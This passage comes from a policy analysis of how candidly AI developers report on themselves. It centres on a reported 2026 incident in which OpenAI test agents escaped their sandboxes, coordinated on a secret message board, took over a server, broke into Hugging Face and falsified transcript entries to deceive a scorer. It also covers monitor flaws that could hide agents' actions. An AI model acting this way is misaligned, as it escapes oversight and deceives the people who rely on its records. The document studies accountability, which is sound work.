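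This makes it hard for a company to deny or ignore a flaw that a competitor has found. It has less effect on flaws that the company's own staff find, which the company can often fix without telling anyone. Without a separate record of those flaws, nobody can tell whether Project Zero has made companies more candid in general.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's already released models, and both published their results in August. Each gave the other access through its developer API, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. The testers could see how a model behaved, but they could not see the other company's training data or internal records.

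Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than its own models did. It also judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were uncertain, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

Each company therefore published something unflattering about its own models, though it is less clear that either admitted anything new. OpenAI had already reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that these models often made up facts, so the comparison with Anthropic's models added context to a known weakness.

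Anthropic also reported that models from both companies, except o3, sometimes agreed with users too readily. Competitors should have little reason to publish a fault they share. Both companies want a reputation for safety as well as customers, which may explain why Anthropic published this one. The exercise was also voluntary and reciprocal. A company that treats its partner harshly can expect the same in return, or no invitation to a second round, so goodwill may have made both reports more balanced but less probing.

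The choice of tests may also have mattered. Each company used tests that its own staff had designed, and may have used similar ones while developing its own models. Those models could then score better without being safer in general.

### Which claims need a neutral check?

Readers don't have to trust a competitor's report if they can check it by repeating a test or comparing two public documents. For example, they can test for a security flaw that anyone can trigger, or compare a drug's advertisement with its licence to see whether the advertisement recommends the drug for patients the licence excludes. The competitor's motive still affects which faults it looks for.

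A claim that one product is worse than another usually needs a neutral evaluator, because the result depends on which tests the competitor chose and how it scored them. The same is true of a total that depends on a contested definition, such as the total of India's subsidies. A neutral evaluator can set the method before anyone knows the results and apply it to both sides.

Whoever checks a competitor's accusation has to be independent of both companies, which is difficult when the industry runs the system. In Britain, the trade association appoints the appeal board that hears disputes over drug advertising, but independent members must be in the majority for every case. Such a board can protect a company from a competitor's false accusation, but it can do little about faults that no company reports. Sweden's routine monitoring has been more useful for those.

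Competitors are a poor source on what happens inside another company. Finding out requires an employee who is willing to talk or an investigator with access to the records.

Some claims about AI models fall between these cases. If a developer finds a prompt that makes a competitor's model explain how to produce a pathogen, anyone with access to the model could repeat the test, but publishing the prompt would be dangerous. The competitor can also change the model before others try it. A neutral evaluator could instead receive the prompt privately, run it on the same version of the model and publish only whether the claim was true.

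## What happened when AI developers and outsiders reported on the same events?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An *agent* is a model set up to carry out long tasks on its own by running commands and using other software.) Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups all published accounts of the attack within six weeks. Readers can compare OpenAI's self-report with outside reports on the same event, including one from an outsider that didn't need OpenAI's permission.

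The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran such tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

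### Who published first

Hugging Face published first, without knowing who had attacked it. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and it told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server appeared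 in Hugging Face's records. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

| Date (2026) | Who reported | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on OpenAI's models |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical reconstruction, with evidence from its own systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had used a secret message board, and related activity went back to May |
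| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report, including warning signs that staff had missed or not acted on |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page report on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |

By 21 July, Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence from OpenAI would probably have delayed exposure only briefly. The disclosure models predict that a party in that position will admit the problem quickly. It is less clear what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. OpenAI's own monitoring had raised an alert, so its staff might have found the breach without help, but they could then have chosen whether to disclose it.

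California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. But in OpenAI's chronology, the internal alert came before that conversation, although staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

### How long OpenAI had known

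OpenAI's August report also describes the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were exchanging messages through a server meant only for supplying software. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

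In early July the agents' activity disabled the server, and responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

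OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage, although other staff had seen it. Similarly, in the American prison report, one part of the government left out figures that another part held. OpenAI's statement of 21 July omitted a great deal of what was known to at least some employees, but it may have omitted much less of what its writers knew. No outsider has been able to establish who told whom.

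The message board is easier to judge. During the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, so the people handling the incident knew about the board before OpenAI's announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the board's first public disclosure to 5 August. OpenAI may have withheld this information to avoid an error after one day's work, or to avoid drawing attackers to flaws that other companies had not yet fixed. But disclosing only that the agents had cooperated would have helped attackers very little.

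The table compares three of OpenAI's admissions.

| What OpenAI admitted | When someone there knew | When the public learned | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its models had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, from its own records |
| Agents had used a secret message board | late May | 5 August | METR and Redwood, who started work on 29 July |
| Staff had let a test continue after an alert | 27 June | 26 August | probably only OpenAI's own staff |

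OpenAI was quickest to admit the fact that an outsider was closest to proving. That fits the theory, but any investigation would proceed in the same order, from who did it to how it happened and why nobody stopped it. The last row fits the theory less well, because OpenAI published a damaging fact that outsiders had little chance of finding.

OpenAI's description of the second model changed between the first account and the later ones. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's July description of it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol and as a pre-release model. In August, OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The July wording may have been loose, but the difference matters to customers, who have more reason to worry about a model that is about to reach them. OpenAI also wrote in August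 that a different model, from the same family as its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, had taken part in a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. This is consistent with its separate statement that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but a reader who saw only that statement would not have learned about the related model.

### Who controlled the outside investigation

Hugging Face worked from its own records and could publish what it liked, while METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of this arrangement in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

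OpenAI invited the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, and they agreed on the scope on 29 July. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI paid them no fee, but it let them use its models for the analysis free of charge, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes.

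The arrangement avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old audit market because the investigators had no fee to lose, but they could still lose future access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They add that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors admit this, and the admission lets readers allow for the bias, although they can't tell which sentences the investigators softened.

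OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw came from the last seven days. Those seven days are about a tenth of the time between the first known message-board post, on 12 May, and 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. OpenAI chose 26 June because, it said, agents first gained administrator control of the server that day, and 13 July because they made their last serious attempt on Hugging Face on that date.

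The investigation answered seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had publicly proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was yes, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. It was also the only question whose answer could shift some responsibility to people outside OpenAI.

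The agreed scope excluded several matters:

- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate
- how far the agents had compromised other systems
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right remedies

The excluded matters are mostly those for which the company was most open to blame. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

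### What the investigators gained by writing down what was missing

The investigators' access grew as they worked. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and the reasoning it produced), which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second draft, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them again and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

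The investigators used the additional records to correct mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage in a joint project, but learned on the third visit that one agent had given itself that name. OpenAI presumably preferred handing over more data to facing a published report that called its data inadequate. If so, the investigators had some power over the company even though it could edit their text, because removing a statement about missing evidence would have looked worse than supplying the evidence.

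The investigators also used the larger set to check whether OpenAI was withholding transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had withheld many agents' transcripts, many messages would have had no match. The investigators concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

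Measuring candour requires an estimate of how many events there were to report, including those left out, and using one record to find gaps in another helps provide it. Both records here came from OpenAI, so comparing them would not have revealed a deletion that removed an agent from both, though the investigators saw no sign of one. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts.

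### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators disagreed most clearly about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) read Hugging Face's 29 July reconstruction as confirmation that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Hugging Face later edited its account, replacing strong wording about an answer key with a more cautious statement about apparent connections, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

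Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate a correct answer for any task in the test. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, and to fail them for cheating. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could deceive it. (The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.)

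The difference affects how dangerous the behaviour looks. A model that tries to falsify the record of its own actions is more worrying than one that takes a shortcut by looking up an answer, because its supervisors rely on that record as evidence. At least a fifth of the agents in the data expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent falsified some entries. All the falsified entries that investigators found were small tests. When agents stated a motive in their reasoning, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But people investigating such an incident read the same transcripts, so falsified entries could mislead them too.

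In its August post, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also wrote that many agents had continued attacking Hugging Face days after they had a correct answer, because of how they thought the test was scored. The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ in emphasis. OpenAI had moved closer to the investigators' reading since July, and the investigators say their work partly informed its report. The outside report may have made OpenAI's fuller, but OpenAI's staff were reading the same transcripts and might have reached the same conclusion alone.

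Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The investigators didn't print the instructions either, but they wrote that these clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another. This is unfavourable to the models, since they had not misunderstood the task, and somewhat favourable to OpenAI. Forlini also found that the technical report contained none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. But OpenAI quoted several messages in a shorter post it published the same day, so anyone scoring its candour would have to read both documents.

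OpenAI was more forthcoming than the investigators about its own part in the failure. It wrote that unauthorised communication between agents had increased over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems. The investigators could not examine training. The details of the late May sighting and the decision of 27 June also come from OpenAI's account. The outside report contained more information about the agents than OpenAI's account did, but less about the company's mistakes.

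### Claims that nobody checked

The two August reports came out on the same day but do not verify each other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, which makes it a party's own hired expert.

Several claims that favour OpenAI therefore rest mainly on its word. One is that the incident did not affect customer data. Another is that, if the monitoring system in place by late August had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

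A separate outside review has some bearing on the monitoring claim. While one team was investigating the attack, METR and Redwood were also conducting the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring described earlier. Its results became public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators found one flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all of a user's permissions.

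OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so their findings don't refute a claim about the later version. The findings do show that a monitor can miss agents that try to avoid it, and the agents in the July attack had taken a strong interest in altering their records.

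OpenAI has since used the outside report in its defence. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, a Vanguard USA article relaying NBC Los Angeles, paraphrases a spokesperson as saying in November that the company had "commissioned and published" an independent report. METR and Redwood published the report themselves and took no fee for it. The spokesperson was answering a lawsuit in which the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards is a central issue, but the investigators had been excluded from judging those safeguards, so their report is not a general endorsement of OpenAI.

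### Why did OpenAI admit as much as it did?

METR and Redwood's investigation cannot have caused the admission of 21 July, because the parties only agreed to the investigation eight days later. It could have influenced later admissions. By 5 August, when OpenAI's staff described the message board in public, the investigators had spent two days with its contents and given the company a first draft. OpenAI knew by then that other people would eventually write about the board.

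But OpenAI was under several other pressures. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and published its own reconstruction. Journalists were following the story, and employees who had seen the early warnings could have spoken to them. Companies that suffer security breaches often publish detailed accounts so that others can protect themselves, and OpenAI gave this as its reason. It also had to persuade customers and officials that it understood the failure before it released more powerful models. We can't tell from one company's response to one attack which of these pressures mattered, or whether OpenAI would have written a less candid report without METR and Redwood.

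The case does show that a developer may publish serious failings before any outsider has proved them, and that doing so can harm the developer. Axios' headline on the day of the report was *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the warning signs came from OpenAI's own text. In November, California's lawyers alleged that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Much of what OpenAI had volunteered in August supports that allegation.

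In the worked example of the firm with a fault to report, the more the firm stands to lose by admitting the fault, the more attractive silence becomes, unless silence is also penalized. California is trying to penalize silence, since it also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests and of obstructing the state's inquiries. No court has yet tested any of these allegations. Other developers will probably draw conclusions from how the court treats the August admissions. If those admissions become the main evidence against OpenAI, while companies that reported more vaguely go unpunished, the next technical report after an incident may be shorter.

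### The incidents with fewer witnesses

Hugging Face noticed the attack, kept records and published them. Developers seem to have been slower to disclose other incidents that had no such witness. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

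Those last cases are the closest parallel in the AI evidence to the Ecuadorian firms that admitted revenue once the tax authority had found it. An admission that follows an outsider's discovery is weak evidence of candour, because the developer has little left to hide on that point. Delay is also an imperfect measure of candour. If two breaches happened in May and both were disclosed in September, a developer that found its breach in August has been more candid than one that knew in May. Comparing them fairly requires the date each developer found out, which usually only the developer can supply.

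On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By then, the July attack had set off what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls a wave of admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. The promise addresses a weakness exposed by the attack, which was that staff who saw the early signs had not recognised their importance. A researcher could compare disclosures before and after the framework, but would find it hard to credit any improvement to outsiders because the framework, the attack and several official investigations all came within about two months.

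By November the attorney general's office was saying that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The office also says OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about the incidents, so readers can't tell how many were as serious as the attack on Hugging Face and how many were trivial. A high count may also reflect a thorough search.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had earlier documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR responded to the attack by calling for developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Outsiders could compare companies if their logs used the same definition. California's figure of 80 and METR's dozens come from different periods and may count different things,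 so OpenAI's larger number doesn't show that its agents escape more often.

OpenAI seems to have given its invited investigators much more than it gave the state. METR and Redwood received over a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks. California served a subpoena in September and, according to its complaint, received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and a company has ordinary legal reasons to be careful with a prosecutor. Even so, the contrast suggests that a more powerful outsider may not get a fuller account. The investigators had no power to punish OpenAI and had agreed not to judge its conduct, which probably made it easier for the company to open its records.

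### Reviews agreed in advance

An investigation that starts after an incident comes too late to affect the developer's first statements. If a developer knows beforehand that an outsider will review its report, it can be more candid from the start.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a test of whether outside reports make self-reporting more candid, and the results so far are mixed. As described earlier, METR's criticism of the February 2026 report seemed likely to improve the text, but the public version of the August report was still vaguer than the private one about how much AI had sped up research. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, so Anthropic had every reason to expect another review, yet this was not enough to get the detail into the public version. Anthropic did let METR see the fuller version, which a company trying to hide the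 detail would have avoided.

OpenAI announced a larger programme of this kind in November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models for risks. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it may give them such things as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

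These subjects include some that the August investigation had to leave out, notably training and safeguards. The terms are more restrictive than the list suggests, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. The magazine has a reason to be critical, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but it takes most of these terms from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

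Some restrictions are defensible, since developers worry that an evaluator could carry one company's secrets to another. Letting the company choose which staff an assessor interviews is harder to justify on those grounds, because OpenAI could bind her to secrecy whomever she interviewed. That choice also matters a good deal for candour. The most damaging facts in OpenAI's August report concerned what one team saw in late May and what the staff on call decided on 27 June, and an assessor who could speak only to people the company had selected would have had little chance of learning either.

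## Do the new AI rules create the kind of check that the evidence supports?

No American AI law in force in 2026 required OpenAI to admit outside assessors, which is partly why it could choose which staff they could interview. California has required large developers to report on themselves since January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law that requires this.

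These laws penalise developers for failing to disclose as well as for making false statements, which the theory of disclosure favours. They do much less to address the problem seen in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. Under nearly every AI rule and agreement so far, the developer still chooses the outside reviewer, and none of the American ones provides for back-checks of the reviewer's work.

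### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train *frontier models*, the ones that take the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a missing report and a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Because misleading statements count, a developer can violate the law with a report that is true but one-sided, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

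New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's law after Governor Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so it may later require more than the statute does.

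The European Union gives its regulator more power than either state does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They must also have independent evaluators test it, unless a similar model has already proved safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can demand documents itself and appoint its own experts to test a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which means it can punish selective disclosure. The fine can be up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

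The G7's Hiroshima process relies on a voluntary questionnaire about how developers manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

The American laws leave room for silence about incidents, because they define an incident narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording and covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
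- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that damage exceeds $1 billion
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, but OpenAI might still have had to report it as the last kind of event, because the agents tried to deceive the test's scorer and some falsified records. However, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents were deceiving a scoring program rather than OpenAI, or that the Act excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring it out. Under a law like this, a developer might therefore not have had to tell the state about the best-documented AI incident of the year.

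Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms have a similar reason not to measure their own pollution.

Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. They could compare the two accounts of an event, much as researchers compared logbooks with camera footage. Nobody else could, because developers' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymised totals.

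### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law as a possible next phase of regulation, in which companies have to describe their safety processes and also show that they work.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve the same client, although even Gujarat's old system did.

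The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. This scope helps candour because the section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a conscientious auditor would have to compare public claims with internal records. She is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, and to any other material she reasonably needs. With that access, she could notice that a public report was vaguer than the private one, as METR did at Anthropic.

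The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer left any out. The legislature evidently saw the value of audits of incident reporting, because Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if that law requires them. The auditor also judges the developer largely against its own promises. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to promise on most of them, and modest promises are easier to keep.

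The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report. The developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives state officials a right only to the redacted version. An auditor who disagreed with a redaction might not be able to say so, because the developer can bind her to confidentiality.

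Employees may be reluctant to talk to the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but not those who report them to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

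A developer that skips the audit, publishes nothing or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the worked example, a penalty for silence made a firm candid only if the penalty was larger than the firm's loss from disclosing everything. A serious admission could easily cost a large developer more than $3 million in sales or lawsuits. But publishing nothing would attract attention, so a developer with something to hide would more likely publish a report with little detail and hope that the auditor accepted it.

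### California's rules for auditors

California has rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them, at market rates and regardless of the result. Each auditor must report yearly to the state on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings on any particular company.

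A developer might hire an auditor anyway, because a court hearing a claim of harm from an AI system can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit, especially a favourable one. SB 813 also draws on competitors' knowledge by requiring the groups that advise on standards to include engineers from rival AI companies as well as safety experts.

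The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Their reports must list anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access. METR and Redwood bargained for much the same right at OpenAI. Under the law, however, the auditor's report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

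Auditors can't evaluate their own work or audit a company that employed them for related work in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version stops them only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work at the company afterwards still has a reason to please it.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who doesn't correct it from the register. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify auditors, and that didn't make their reports honest. But auditors in California must keep the evidence for their findings for ten years, which would make it easier for a second auditor to check their work if the state ever asked for one.

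### What companies have agreed to without a law

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to check them again, and a board committee to receive the results, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. It also doesn't commit anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

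CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that the companies and the White House agreed on in early December. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will also meet to write common standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns may raise antitrust problems. The common standards could also leave out faults the whole industry shares, since none of the companies would gain by pointing them out.

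Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promise to embed evaluators. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model design. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

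METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic says an evaluator should be financially independent of the company it evaluates, yet it is paying the consulting company Accenture to be another of its embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Their argument is supported by Strobl and Xia's finding that credit ratings were more distorted when the agency had more business at stake. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled.

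### The six features compared

The table compares the rules and agreements on features that mattered in the earlier evidence. OpenAI's assessors are the four organisations that signed agreements with it in November.

| Rule or agreement | Who selects the outsider | Who pays | Access | Back-checks | Published without the developer's approval | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | Not specified for evaluators | Adequate for the tests | Not routine, but the Commission can test a model itself | Not required | Yes |
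| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No outsider required | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All material reasonably necessary | No | Publication required, with the developer's redactions | Yes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | Not specified | No | Not required | No |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not required | No |
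| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Close to an employee's | No | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No | Not settled | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Varies, with limits set by OpenAI | No | Depends on the agreement | No |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | No outsider required | – | – | – | – | No |

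METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives METR the most access and freedom to publish, and METR has no fee to lose. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law would stop it from choosing someone else. Illinois requires an audit but leaves the developer more control over who does it and what the public reads. Nobody has combined Illinois's audit requirement with METR's freedom to publish, although the two seem compatible.

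Adding the missing parts of the Gujarat reform would require little new administration. From January 2027, Illinois and New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. A legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state assign auditors at random from California's list of designated organisations, or one like it. DLA Piper reports that under the draft Great American AI Act, a proposal in Congress, the federal government would license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

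Back-checks would be harder for AI audits than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the chimney again. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, but she would have more trouble rechecking a judgement, such as whether a developer's internal controls are adequate, because two honest auditors could disagree. Illinois makes any recheck more difficult by letting developers stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. Even so, Duflo and colleagues needed to back-check only a fifth of the readings, and an AI auditor would have less reason to skip work if she knew that someone might repeat part of it.

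### Objections and replies

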